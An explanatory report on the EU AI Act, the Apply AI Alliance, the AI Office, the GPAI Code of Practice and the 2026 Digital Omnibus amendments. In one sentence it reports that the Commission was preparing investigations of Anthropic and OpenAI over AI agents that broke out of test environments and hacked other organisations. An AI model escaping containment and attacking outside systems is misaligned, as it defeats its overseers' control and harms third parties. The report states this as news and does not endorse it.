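# The Apply AI Alliance and the EU AI Act: its relation to the AI Office and the Digital Omnibus

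## The AI Act and the bodies and tools that carry it out

The Apply AI Alliance is a forum where companies, public bodies, researchers and civil society discuss the use of AI with policy makers. The European Commission, the executive of the European Union, opened it on 8 October 2025. The Alliance has no powers under the AI Act, the EU's law on artificial intelligence, but it is easy to mistake for part of the regulator because it gives input to the AI Office, the Commission department that enforces part of the Act.

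### What the Act regulates

The Commission proposed the AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) in 2021, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024. The Act mostly regulates AI systems according to how they are used. A program that ranks holiday photographs and one that ranks job applicants may work similarly, but the Act places heavy duties only on the second use, where a bad result can keep someone from getting a job.

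*AI Act*, the European Commission's overview of the law, describes four levels of risk for AI systems. The Act bans practices that carry an unacceptable risk, such as social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. High-risk systems are legal, but their providers must meet requirements, including ones on risk management, data quality, documentation and human oversight. Limited-risk systems must meet transparency requirements, so a chatbot has to tell people that they are not talking to a human. All other systems, which make up most AI, are classed as minimal risk, and the Act leaves them largely unregulated.

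An AI system can be high-risk in two ways, and the difference matters in the later dispute over deadlines. The first is under product safety law. A system is high-risk if it is a safety component of a product regulated under the EU laws listed in Annex I of the Act, or is itself such a product, and those laws require an outside body to check it. The Commission gives the example of AI in robot-assisted surgery. A system can also be high-risk under Annex III, which lists sensitive uses such as sorting CVs, scoring exams and deciding who gets a loan. Firms that sell CV-sorting software may never have dealt with product inspectors, whereas makers of surgical robots have done so for decades.

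General-purpose AI (GPAI) models, such as the large language models behind ChatGPT, have no single use, so they fit poorly into a scheme that regulates AI by its uses. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, and the Parliament added a chapter on them to the original proposal during the negotiations, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research briefing updated in October 2026. This chapter regulates models by their capabilities. Every provider of a GPAI model must document it for the authorities and for companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of the most advanced models, those that may pose "systemic risk", must also assess and reduce the danger of large-scale harm. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists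 chemical and biological incidents, cyberattacks and loss of control among these dangers.

The Act's rules take effect in stages. The bans applied from February 2025 and the GPAI duties from August 2025. Most of the remaining duties, including those for the high-risk uses in Annex III, were to start on 2 August 2026, the general date of application. The duties for high-risk AI in regulated products were to follow on 2 August 2027. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a 2026 amendment, has since moved the two high-risk dates to December 2027 and August 2028. When the Alliance launched in October 2025, the original dates still applied, so a company with an Annex III system had less than ten months before its duties were due to start.

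### One office with two jobs

The AI Office is part of the Commission, not an independent agency. The tasks listed in the European Commission's *European AI Office* fall into two groups. The first is supervising GPAI models: the Office develops tests for them, decides which ones pose systemic risk, investigates possible breaches and asks for corrections. The second is promoting AI: it helps companies find places to test their systems, supports start-ups, and works on policies meant to get more European firms using the technology. Its six units include "AI Safety" and "Regulation and Compliance" as well as "AI Innovation and Policy Coordination" and "AI for Societal Good".

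Of the AI Office's 140 staff, 40 work on AI safety (Agence Europe, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, put the unit that evaluates models at 36 people. Those are small numbers for supervising the largest AI companies in the world. Most of the office does other work, though some of that is also regulation.

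The Alliance is part of the AI Office's work to promote AI. The Commission calls it the main forum for coordination between AI providers, industry, academia and the public sector. One advantage of housing it in the AI Office is that a hospital or machine builder that complains about the Act in a discussion of AI adoption reaches the department that drafts the guidelines. The worry is that the office has a reason to sympathise with firms that say the rules are in their way, because its success depends partly on how many firms adopt AI. Model providers that speak up in the Alliance are also addressing the office that supervises them.

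The Commission's enforcement powers over GPAI providers took effect on 2 August 2026. Under Article 91, it can demand documents and information. If these do not settle whether a provider complies, or if there is a systemic risk to investigate, Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model and require access to it. Under Article 93, the Commission can then call on the provider to comply, to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model from the European market. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

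The powers cover new models first, and models that were already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission announced this delay in a notice, which the Maltese data protection authority (IDPC) reprinted as *European Commission receives final version of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025).

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, the lowest step in its enforcement powers, on 24 August 2026, three weeks after those powers began, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Bloomberg had reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI over AI agents that broke out of test environments and hacked other organisations. The Commission had not opened them as of 6 December 2026. Stanciuc (2026) wrote in *EU 'currently assessing'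 OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that they could begin that month or slip to January.

National authorities enforce the Act for most AI systems, as opposed to models, although the Omnibus also gave the AI Office some of this work. For reporting breaches, the European Commission has set up a complaint tool for the systems that the AI Office supervises, a confidential channel for whistleblowers, and another for companies that build on someone else's model and think its provider is breaking the rules. The Alliance does not take these reports.

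The Act has three advisory bodies. The AI Board is made up of representatives from the member states, who coordinate the work of their national authorities and advise the Commission on AI policy. The Scientific Panel consists of 60 independent experts who support the AI Office and the national authorities in enforcement. The Advisory Forum, which started late, is the Act's own body for stakeholders, with members from industry, small companies, academia, think tanks and civil society. On paper, its membership looks much like that of the Alliance, which has no legal basis in the Act.

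### The Code of Practice, and why signing it is not enough

Most companies use voluntary tools to apply the Act well before they are inspected. For providers of GPAI models, the important one is the GPAI Code of Practice, published on 10 July 2025. Thirteen independent experts wrote it, with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). It has three chapters. The chapters on transparency and copyright apply to all GPAI providers and turn the general duties of Article 53 into specific steps, such as filling in a standard form about the model. The chapter on safety and security applies only to the few companies whose models may pose systemic risk, and covers their extra duties under Article 55.

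Any current or future provider of a GPAI model can sign the code of practice. In *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the European Commission promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty than companies that prove compliance in other ways. Signatories also have ongoing contact with the regulator through a Signatory Taskforce, which the AI Office chairs. Under Article 101, the Commission must take commitments made in a code into account when it sets a fine.

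The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a provider that opts out of a chapter loses the benefit for that part of the law. xAI, the developer of the Grok models, signed only the safety and security chapter, so it has to show by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright duties.

The number of signatories has gone down, if anything. Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) reported 26 at the start of August 2025, with Meta refusing. By September 2026 the Commission's list had 21 names plus xAI, though the Commission warns that new signatures can take a while to appear. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were all there. (A separate code, on marking AI-generated content, has more than 180 signatories, and the two are easy to mix up.)

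A signature does not create a legal presumption of compliance, although Mondaq's *AI Act*, a law firm's commentary, said that adherence should bring "a presumption of compliance". The Act attaches that presumption to harmonised standards, which are technical standards that the European standardisation bodies draft at the Commission's request. Under Article 40, a high-risk system or GPAI model that conforms to such a standard is presumed to conform to the legal requirements the standard covers, once the Commission has published the standard's reference in the EU's Official Journal.

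Harmonised standards and the Code differ in who bears the burden of proof. If a provider shows that it followed a harmonised standard, the law presumes that it complies, and an authority that disagrees has to rebut that presumption. A provider that signed the Code can rely on it under Article 53 to demonstrate compliance. This is a good argument, since the Commission and the AI Board have both found the Code adequate, but it creates no presumption. The AI Office can therefore find that the provider fell short of Article 53 or 55 without having to rebut anything first. Anthropic and OpenAI both signed the Code and still received requests for information in October 2026.

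In its answers on standardisation, the Commission describes codes and standards as similar practical tools, but calls the presumption of conformity "unique to harmonised standards". The Code of Practice seems to be meant as a stopgap, since Article 53 allows providers to rely on it only until a harmonised standard is published.

A standard for GPAI models may take some time. The European Parliament found that, as of October 2026, the Commission had not yet requested one. The Commission requested standards for high-risk systems in May 2023, but the standardisation bodies missed two deadlines, and the first standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026. No GPAI provider can therefore currently have the presumption of conformity, even if it signs the Code, which is the closest available substitute.

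### The AI Pact

The AI Pact is older and less demanding than the Code. The Commission started it before the Act entered into force to get organisations to prepare early, and the first companies signed its pledges on 25 September 2024. The Commission's *AI Pact* divides it into two "pillars". The first is a network that anyone can join, including charities, academics and civil servants. Members attend webinars on the Act and share experience, and the AI Office learns what they are finding difficult. The second is a set of pledges for companies that provide or deploy AI systems. Each signatory promises at least to adopt a strategy for governing its use of AI, work out which of its systems are likely to count as high-risk, and teach its staff about AI. More than half have made further promises, such as human oversight or the labelling of deepfakes.

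The pledges are not legally binding, and keeping them does not prove that a company complies with the Act. A company that makes them gets practice, some publicity, and a reason to make an inventory of its AI systems before an authority asks for one. The inventory may well be the most useful of these for a bank or a retailer, because a company needs to know which AI systems it has before it can meet the high-risk rules for them.

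Agence Europe's *Meta notably absent among EU AI Pact signatories* reported 115 signatories at the pact's launch, with Meta and Mistral both absent. By July 2026 the pact had more than 230 signatories, but neither company had joined. Companies can sign until the AI Act applies in full.

According to a text that survives in the Western Balkans Info Hub's *European AI Office*, the Commission planned the Pact in 2024 as part of the European AI Alliance, the forum that the Apply AI Alliance later replaced. In April 2025 the Commission was still sending Pact members to that forum's website to share their internal guidelines. The older forum therefore hosted some preparation for the Act, though it had no role in the Act itself.

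### The Service Desk

The Commission opened the AI Act Service Desk on 8 October 2025, the same day it launched the Alliance. The Service Desk helps people find out what the Act requires of them, while the Alliance is where people can give the Commission input on AI policy.

The European Commission's *Commission launches AI Act Service Desk and Single Information Platform* (2025) describes a public website with three tools. The AI Act Explorer lets users browse the text of the law. In the Compliance Checker, users fill in a questionnaire about their system and their role to see which duties may apply. For questions that neither tool can settle, users can submit an online form and get a reply from a team of specialists who work with the AI Office. The Commission had decided to hire outside help for the service desk, and MLex's *EU Commission opens tender for AI Act service desk* (2025) reported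 a planned launch in summer 2025 and a contract to August 2027, with a possible extension into 2028. On that plan, the contract could run out before the last of the postponed high-risk rules applies.

The Act requires the AI Office to run a single information platform, which gives the website its legal basis. The answers have no legal force. *EU Commission advances AI Act rollout with new Service Desk*, a note the law firm RPC published at the launch, calls the checker's results "indicative" and cautions that nobody yet knows how reliable or quick the written replies will be. A company that acted on a wrong answer would presumably still have to defend itself before its supervisory authority, though it could at least show that it had asked.

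In August 2026, when most of the Act began to apply, the European Commission's *EU AI Act Compliance Checker* was still in beta and worked only in English. The Commission had promised the platform in all 24 official languages by early 2026. The Commission does not appear to have published how many questions the desk has answered.

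## The founding of the Alliance in October 2025 and the task it was given

The Apply AI Alliance replaced an older forum with a wider brief, the European AI Alliance. The European Commission opened that forum in June 2018, when it also appointed 52 experts to advise it on AI, according to its *Commission appoints expert group on AI and launches the European AI Alliance* (2018). The experts acted as the forum's steering group, and members could comment on their draft ethics guidelines. The Commission's *The European AI Alliance* describes the forum as one of the channels for comments on the 2020 white paper that preceded the AI Act. The forum grew to more than 4,000 members, according to AI4Europe, an EU-funded AI platform.

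### The consultations of 2025

By 2025 the AI Act was law, and the Commission was worried that too few companies used AI. The European Commission's *Apply AI Strategy* (2025) reported that 13.5 percent of EU businesses did. To prepare the Strategy, the AI Office ran a public consultation from 9 April to 4 June 2025. According to the European Commission's *Commission launches public consultation and call for evidence* (2025), the consultation was mainly about adoption, but the AI Office also asked what made the AI Act hard to implement and what help people wanted.

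The results appear in the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025), the analysis that accompanied the Omnibus proposal. The consultation drew 230 responses, including 131 from companies and business associations, 14 from NGOs, three from trade unions and one from a consumer organisation. A parallel call for evidence, a formal invitation to comment before the Commission drafts a proposal, drew 287 responses.

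Of the 90 companies, 29 named regulatory uncertainty as a barrier to AI, and 52 AI developers described uncertainty about the Act's scope and rules as the major obstacle to compliance. Respondents asked for guidelines and standards, and some suggested regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test systems under an authority's supervision. Others objected to the rules themselves and called the impact assessments and conformity assessments for high-risk systems duplicative. A guideline can help a company that doesn't understand a rule, but it does much less for one that understands the rule and finds it too expensive.

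The Commission also held 17 sectoral meetings between September 2024 and June 2025, and two high-level ones with chief executives and other participants. Attendance, which the Commission lists in an annex to the Strategy, varied widely. About 800 people came to the public-sector meeting, which was open to all. The two manufacturing meetings were for experts only and had about 15 and 10 participants. Small groups can discuss issues in more detail, but about 25 people is a small sample of a sector with 2.2 million enterprises. Robotics, pharmaceuticals, defence and electronic communications also had only expert meetings.

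When the Commission published the Strategy on 8 October 2025, it concluded that "uncertainty and lack of guidance" were the biggest obstacles to implementing the Act and were slowing the uptake of AI. Six weeks later, the European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) listed the same consultation among those behind the proposal to amend the Act. So the Commission had already used a consultation about AI adoption to collect complaints about regulation before the Alliance had done any work.

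### Help with the Act and talk about adoption

The Strategy covers these two subjects separately. Section 3.4, on trust in the European market, covers help with the Act. It presents the Service Desk and promises guidelines on which systems are high-risk and on how the Act fits with other EU laws. The Commission aimed to publish the high-risk guidelines in the first quarter of 2026 and the others from the third quarter. On the dates then in force, companies with Annex III systems would have had about four months between the end of the first quarter and the start of their duties.

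The Alliance appears in section 4, on governance. The Commission wanted to turn the existing forum into a place where stakeholders and policy makers discuss the "impact, barriers and opportunities" of AI in particular sectors. The section does not give the Alliance the job of explaining the Act or collecting views on how to change it.

Footnote 87 makes the division more explicit. The European Commission keeps the AI Pact, the voluntary scheme for early preparation, as a main route for hearing from stakeholders about regulation, and promises that the various inputs will complement each other. On this reading, a manufacturer should discuss its difficulties with the Act through the Pact and its difficulties with using AI through the Alliance, while the Commission fits the two sets of comments together. The footnote contains no procedure for doing so, and because it is part of a policy paper,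 a company whose comments got lost between the two could not enforce the promise.

The division works well enough for questions. The Service Desk can take the legal question of whether a system is high-risk, and a health workshop suits the practical question of whether hospitals can pool their scans to train a model. The second question also has legal sides, but mostly under other laws. Complaints are harder to sort. If uncertainty about the Act slows the uptake of AI, as the Commission concluded, any honest discussion of barriers to uptake will include the Act.

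The Commission's material is inconsistent on this. The Alliance's About page gives high costs and a lack of interoperable data or expert knowledge as examples of barriers, and leaves out regulation. Yet the same page says members will get news about the AI Act. The platform also has a tag for AI regulation, which appears on the launch notice, *Commission launches the Apply AI Alliance to shape European AI policies*. Even the Strategy's example of useful networking is a developer of compliance tools meeting companies that might buy them.

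The Commission seems to have meant the Alliance to be mainly about adoption, without ever trying to exclude discussion of the Act. A participant may complain about the Act in a workshop, and the AI Office will receive the complaint as evidence about adoption, to which the obvious responses are funding, data and training. Changing the law takes a separate legislative procedure, in which the Alliance has no role.

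### From a workshop to a policy measure

The European Commission describes a yearly cycle on the About page. It starts with workshops held by the Directorates-General, the Commission departments responsible for particular sectors. Stakeholders discuss AI in their own field at these workshops, which are supposed to collect new uses of AI, obstacles, and ideas for policy.

This input goes to the AI Office, which uses it with the sectoral departments to work out possible measures. The department that knows hospitals or farms therefore stays involved after the workshop. The Commission then presents the measures at an annual AI Office gathering.

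Under this scheme, stakeholders make their suggestions at the workshop. They may well get to comment again at the gathering, but only after officials have finished drafting. The published description does not require the Commission to reply to suggestions or explain why it dropped them, so a participant whose idea disappeared would have to ask what happened to it.

The Strategy also included sectoral boards, which the AI Office was to set up "to discuss and monitor the strategy's implementation". These could have filled part of the gap, because a standing board can check at later meetings whether earlier promises were kept. The cycle presented to members on the About page includes the workshops and the gathering but no boards, though the Commission may have left them for later.

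The AI Observatory, planned for the second quarter of 2026, is to produce indicators of how AI affects each sector and the labour market, and to support the sectoral discussions. If it works, the Commission could check workshop testimony against its indicators. For instance, a trade association may report that its members are abandoning AI projects while the adoption figures for that sector are rising.

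The AI Board, made up of the member states' representatives, remains the main forum for discussing AI with national governments. The Commission is to inform it regularly about the Alliance's activities, and the Board's subgroup on innovation is the main working group for carrying out the Strategy. Governments can therefore follow the Strategy through their permanent seats on the Board, while companies and civil society groups depend on invitations.

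### Who can join and who gets invited

Anyone interested in European AI policy, including individuals and organisations from outside Europe, can join the Alliance without an invitation. Members can post papers, opinions and recommendations on the platform and advertise their events.

An organisation that wants to attend the workshops or the gathering, however, has to join the Stakeholders' Catalogue, a private group on the same platform, and write a short post about itself. The European Commission's *Stakeholders' Catalogue* lists who is eligible: companies, universities and research organisations, business and consumer associations, consultancies, civil society organisations, public bodies, financial institutions, social partners (employers' organisations and trade unions), and religious or philosophical communities. Individual citizens cannot join, although the Strategy includes them among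 the Alliance's stakeholders.

The European Commission also restricts the Catalogue by location, but it words the condition in two ways. Its policy page about the Alliance opens the Catalogue to organisations "based in" the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) and Switzerland, while the Catalogue's own page requires them to be "headquartered" there. An American company with a large office in Dublin could argue that it is based in the EEA, but hardly that it is headquartered there. The stricter wording probably applies, because it appears on the page where organisations sign up. If so, Mistral can enter the Catalogue, but Google, Microsoft and OpenAI cannot unless the Commission accepts a European subsidiary in its own right. All four can still join the Alliance and post on the platform.

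An entry in the Catalogue does not guarantee a place at any event. The Commission calls the Catalogue its "phonebook" and tells organisations that it may contact them, which is much less than the "direct access to policy makers" promised in the Strategy. Neither the About page nor the Catalogue's page lists criteria for choosing among the entries. The Commission has to select when a workshop has 30 seats and hundreds of organisations want one, but without published criteria an outsider cannot tell whether it invited a fair cross-section of a sector or the organisations it already knew.

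Organisations can also search the Catalogue by sector and contact each other without the Commission's involvement, so a small software company may find a customer through it even if it never gets an invitation.

### An invented example: a maker of hiring software

A Belgian company with 30 employees that sells software for ranking job applicants might want to find out whether its product is high-risk, prepare early if it is, and tell the Commission that the rules are deterring customers.

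The company should take the legal question to the Service Desk. Annex III includes hiring, so the Compliance Checker will probably indicate that the system is high-risk. Article 6(3) makes an exception for some systems, such as those that only perform preparatory tasks. A feature that converts CVs into a common format might qualify, but ranking applicants is much harder to describe as preparation. If the company finds the Commission's draft guidelines on this point unclear, it can comment on them in a separate consultation. The consultation form, *Stakeholder consultation on the Draft Guidelines*, invites respondents to point out sections that need clarification. The Alliance is not involved in the legal assessment or the consultation.

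The AI Pact is the scheme meant for preparing early, and the company can join it, attend its webinars and sign the pledges. The Alliance might help a little, since other members may have posted their own compliance guides.

The lost customers are harder to assign to either the Pact or the Alliance. Suppose two retailers cancelled their orders because they did not want the duties that come with using a high-risk system. Under footnote 87, this is a regulatory issue and belongs in the Pact. It is also a barrier to the use of AI, which the Alliance is meant to address. It would be sensible for the supplier to use both, raising the issue in the Pact, posting a short paper on the Alliance's platform, and entering the Catalogue in the hope of a workshop.

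It is not clear which workshop the company would join. The Strategy covers sectors such as healthcare, energy, manufacturing, farming and the public sector. Companies in all of these hire people, but none of the workshops is about hiring. The company could try for the public-sector workshop if it sells to government agencies, but its work for retail customers would be off topic there. A maker of credit-scoring software has a similar problem, because the Commission mentions finance only as a possible later addition to the Strategy's sectors, along with tourism and e-commerce. Because Annex III lists uses of AI while the Strategy lists industries, some of the companies with the most at stake in the high-risk rules have no obvious workshop to attend.

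If the company wanted the Act itself changed, the most direct way to ask for that in October 2025 was to respond to the call for evidence on the Digital Omnibus. The call closed on 14 October, six days after the Alliance opened.

### The opinion of the Economic and Social Committee

The European Economic and Social Committee (EESC) is the EU's advisory body of employers, workers and civil society organisations. It adopted its opinion on the Strategy, *Apply AI Strategy* (2026), on 21 January 2026 by 212 votes to none, with eight abstentions. In it, the committee supports the Alliance and the Observatory, provided that they bring coherence, involve society and lead to effective annual monitoring.

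Its main request is for "formal and meaningful involvement" of employers' organisations, trade unions, civil society and small companies in how the governance bodies are designed and run. It also calls for clear mandates for monitoring and engagement, and public reporting on the results. The Catalogue falls well short of this, because a trade union federation can enter it only on the same terms as a consultancy, and the Commission doesn't have to invite either.

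The EESC also recommends bringing finance, tourism and e-commerce into the Strategy early. Makers of credit-scoring software would then presumably get a workshop, but makers of hiring software would not.

The committee also asks for engagement that is quick and does not add "new administrative layers". This is hard to reconcile with formal involvement, which usually means seats, mandates and minutes. Employers and unions would naturally have sat on the sectoral boards, but those boards would have been a new layer too.

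## The Digital Omnibus on AI, from proposal to law

On 19 November 2025, the Commission proposed amending the AI Act, six weeks after it opened the Alliance and less than nine months before the first high-risk duties were due to start. Companies were supposed to have harmonised standards to help them meet those duties, but none existed.

CEN and CENELEC, the bodies drafting the standards, were first due to deliver them by April 2025, according to a presentation in the document register of the Council of the European Union. In the second quarter of 2025 the Commission issued a new request and moved the deadline to August 2026, the month when the high-risk duties were to begin. Even a standard delivered on time would therefore have come too late for a company that wanted to design its product around it. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC (2025) adopted what they called an exceptional package of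 measures, which included giving six of the most delayed drafts to a small group of experts. They aimed to have the standards ready in the last quarter of 2026.

The member states were also late. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) reported delays in naming the national authorities that enforce the Act and in designating the outside bodies that check certain products before sale. A manufacturer that needed such a check might have found nobody qualified to do it.

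### A start date that depended on the Commission

The Commission proposed delaying the high-risk duties until after it had formally declared that adequate support for compliance was available. The duties would start six months after the declaration for the sensitive uses in Annex III, such as hiring, and 12 months after it for AI in the regulated products of Annex I. If the declaration came late or never came, they would start anyway on 2 December 2027 for Annex III and 2 August 2028 for Annex I.

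Guidelines would also have counted as support, as would "common specifications", which are technical rules that the Commission adopts itself. The Commission could therefore have started the six-month countdown with guidelines alone, without waiting for the standards, and a maker of hiring software would have learned its real deadline six months ahead.

Parliament and the Council dropped the declaration and kept the two final dates. Suppose the Commission had made its declaration on 1 December 2026:

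| | Original Act | Proposal, if declared on 1 December 2026 | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annex III uses (hiring software) | 2 August 2026 | 1 June 2027 | 2 December 2027 |
| Annex I products (surgical robots) | 2 August 2027 | 1 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

In this example, the duties for hiring software start six months later under the final law than under the proposal, and those for surgical robots start eight months later. A later declaration would have narrowed these gaps. A declaration on or after 2 June 2027 would not have changed the start date for Annex III, because the final date would have arrived first.

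The legislators fixed the dates at the latest ones the proposal allowed. Companies lose nothing, because they can plan around a known date that is never earlier than the one they would have faced under the proposal. Any disadvantage falls on job applicants and borrowers, who would have been protected earlier under the proposal if the support tools had been ready sooner.

### Eight months to a law

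The Commission did not carry out an impact assessment, calling the amendments "technical in nature" and arguing that there were no policy options worth comparing. This argument was strange because there was a choice between a conditional start and a fixed one, and the legislators later chose the fixed one.

The Council adopted its negotiating position on 13 March 2026, and two parliamentary committees adopted a joint report five days later, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing from Parliament's research service. The full Parliament voted on its amendments on 26 March. Negotiators had hoped to finish in late April, but according to a commentary on Mondaq, a disagreement over the products in Annex I delayed them.

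Industry groups wanted the AI requirements for these products placed in the EU safety laws that already cover them. Machinery makers largely got this. The final law moves machinery to the part of Annex I where most of the AI Act does not apply directly, and the Commission must write equivalent AI requirements into the machinery rules by August 2028. For other products, the Commission can lift individual duties where product law already protects people equally well. *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), a negotiating table dated 8 May 2026, compares the two institutions' positions with the draft agreement. The recital explaining the Commission's power to lift duties appears only in the draft agreement, which suggests that the negotiators worked it out late.

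The Council promised in a letter of 13 May to accept the agreed text. Parliament approved it on 16 June (European Parliament, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026), with 423 votes in favour, 57 against and 174 abstentions, according to its press release.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), as published in the Official Journal, gives the remaining dates. The Council approved the law on 29 June, the presidents of the two institutions signed it on 8 July, and it was published on 24 July. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the high-risk duties were originally due to start. Until then, a cautious company had to prepare for the original deadline, even though almost everyone expected it to change.

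### What Parliament and the Council changed

Since February 2025 the Act had required companies that provide or use AI systems to ensure their staff had sufficient AI literacy. The Commission proposed replacing this duty with one on itself and the member states to "encourage" training. Parliament and the Council restored the companies' duty in a weaker form. Companies must take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, but do not have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. A bank that runs a sensible course probably complies, even if some employees learn little from it.

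According to Niestadt, the Commission estimated that the amendments could save up to €429.5 million a year in administrative costs. More than half of that maximum, €222.75 million, was to come from lifting the literacy duty, a change that the legislators mostly rejected. The weaker duty will presumably save companies some of this amount, but not all of it.

The literacy provisions also bring the Apply AI Alliance into the law. Under recital 8, the AI Board should adopt recommendations on literacy, while the Alliance "should allow discussion with the wider community". The Commission's proposal had nearly the same wording. Because a recital explains a law without creating duties, this one gives the Alliance a topic to discuss but no powers.

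A provider that relies on the exception for preparatory tasks, as the maker of a CV converter might, decides for itself that its system is not high-risk. The original Act still required the provider to register the system in a public EU database. The Commission proposed to delete that requirement and keep only the provider's internal record, which authorities could request.

The final law keeps the registration but removes two items from the form, including the short summary of why the provider thinks its system is not high-risk. Outsiders can still find out that a company has claimed the exception and which condition it relies on, but they would need an authority's help to check the reasoning. This is a reasonable compromise on paperwork, though the summary was arguably the most useful item on the form for a journalist or a rejected job applicant.

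The original Act gave small and medium-sized companies simpler documentation and lower maximum fines. The Commission proposed to extend this relief to "small mid-caps", companies that have outgrown the small-business definition but have fewer than 750 employees. The legislators agreed, except that the lower maximum fines do not apply when a small mid-cap breaches the Act's outright bans. For most breaches, the maximum fine for a large company is the higher of a fixed sum and a percentage of turnover, while a small mid-cap now faces the lower of the two. For a small mid-cap with a turnover of €100 million, a cap of €15 million or 3 percent of turnover is therefore €3 million instead of €15 million. The Commission estimates that the whole extension is worth about €2.5 million a year, which makes it a minor part of the package.

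Article 50(2) of the AI Act requires providers of generative AI to mark its output so that software can identify it as AI-generated. The duty applied to new systems from 2 August 2026. For systems already on the market, the Commission proposed a grace period until 2 February 2027, which the legislators shortened to end on 2 December 2026. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, points out that the extra time did not cover the Act's other transparency duties, such as telling people that they are talking to a chatbot.

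**"Nudification" and child abuse material.** The Commission proposed no new bans, but the final law adds two, both in force since 2 December 2026. The first covers AI systems that produce realistic intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's consent. The second covers systems that produce child sexual abuse material.

The difficulty was how to treat general image generators, which can produce such material even if their makers never intended it. A provider breaks the law if it sells a system for this purpose, or if it lacks reasonable safeguards and users can foreseeably and repeatedly get such material from the system without significant technical changes. A company whose image generator will undress a named person on request can't defend itself by saying it built the generator for advertising. Users are liable only if they intentionally use a system to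 make the banned material, so generating an image by accident is not a breach.

These bans are the clearest case of the legislators using a bill about compliance costs to address a harm that had become urgent in the meantime. They are also evidence that the Omnibus was not purely a deregulation measure.

### New powers for the AI Office

The AI Office already supervised general-purpose AI models. The Omnibus also makes it the sole supervisor of AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and of AI systems that are part of very large online platforms or search engines, as defined in the EU's Digital Services Act.

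If OpenAI sold a hiring tool built on its own model, the AI Office would supervise it, but a national authority would supervise a similar tool that a Belgian company built on OpenAI's model. Supervision is divided this way because the AI Office is already examining the model in the first case, and a separate national investigation of OpenAI could reach a different conclusion. The drawback is that two competing products may have different supervisors.

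The Commission had proposed this transfer for cases where the same provider develops both the model and the system. The legislators extended it to companies in the same corporate group, which stops a provider from changing its supervisor by putting the model and the product in separate subsidiaries. They also added exceptions for critical infrastructure, the administration of justice, and certain systems that police, border authorities and financial institutions provide, all of which national authorities continue to supervise. National authorities also supervise AI in regulated products, as the Commission had proposed.

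The Commission had also wanted to define the AI Office's enforcement powers later, in an implementing act, but Parliament and the Council wrote them into the law. The office can demand information, enter business premises, copy records, and order a company to give access to its system. It can accept a company's promises to change and make them binding. It can fine a company it finds in breach and impose daily penalties to force compliance. The company can challenge these decisions before the EU's Court of Justice, and the office has to publish its decisions on breaches and binding promises.

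A national authority that suspects a breach in one of these systems can ask the AI Office to look into it. Within four months, the office must either say that it will act or explain why it won't. That is slow for anyone being harmed in the meantime, but it prevents the office from ignoring a request.

The Commission estimated that the AI Office's new supervision work and an EU-level testing scheme would take 53 full-time staff, 15 of whom it could find by moving existing employees. That is a large increase for an office of 140 people. The final law entitles the office to "adequate resources", but subject to the normal budget procedure, so the money is not guaranteed.

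### The case for the delay and the case against it

The main argument for waiting is that companies cannot plan for requirements before their technical details are settled. The Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate, robust and open to human oversight, but engineers also need to know how accurate a system must be and which tests will prove it. A company that guessed in 2026 might have had to redo the work when the standard came out. SMEunited, which represents small businesses, argued that its members must be able to rely on standards and official guidance before the duties apply.

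This argument is stronger for manufacturers covered by EU product laws that let them skip an outside check if they follow harmonised standards. If their product contains high-risk AI, they can skip the check only if they also follow standards or common specifications that cover all of the Act's requirements for such systems. Otherwise they need an outside body, and those bodies were late too, so the missing standards could have kept the product off the market.

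A maker of hiring software, by contrast, assesses its own product, because biometric systems are the only Annex III use that can currently need an outside assessor. It could have done so in August 2026 without standards, though at greater expense and with less certainty about the result. Yet the Annex III uses got the longer postponement, 16 months compared with 12.

The argument against the delay is that the Act was written for these uses. If a biased system rejects a job applicant in 2027, its provider will not yet have to carry out the required data checks or provide for human oversight. The European consumer organisation BEUC objected to the delay and considered the digital omnibus proposals as a whole to go far beyond the "targeted modification" that the Commission described. Data protection law and the Act's bans still give applicants some protection in the meantime, but data protection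 law does not require the provider to test its system before selling it.

The delay also affects systems sold after the new deadlines. Under Article 111(2), a high-risk system that is on the market before the duties start is exempt until its design changes significantly. The exemption covers a whole type and model, so a company that lawfully sells one copy on 1 December 2027 can go on selling identical copies for years. The original Act had a similar exemption, but companies now have 16 more months to put Annex III products on the market in time to qualify. The effect depends on what counts as a significant change, because most software changes often. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

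Raposo (2026) took a third position in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, arguing that the Act regulates too much and demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the Omnibus did not fix this. Raposo called the changes "more cosmetic than real" and concluded that Brussels had only given itself more time.

This is mostly right about the high-risk rules. Apart from machinery, and any duties the Commission later switches off for other products, a provider will have to meet much the same requirements in December 2027 as it would have in August 2026. But the claim is too strong for the law as a whole, because the new bans and the AI Office's powers are real changes, although they add regulation, which Raposo was not asking for.

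Delay is also a good policy if someone uses the extra time. Sixteen months might be enough if the problem was missing standards, but if the requirements themselves are too heavy, as Raposo believes, companies will have the same complaint in 2027 and more documents to read.

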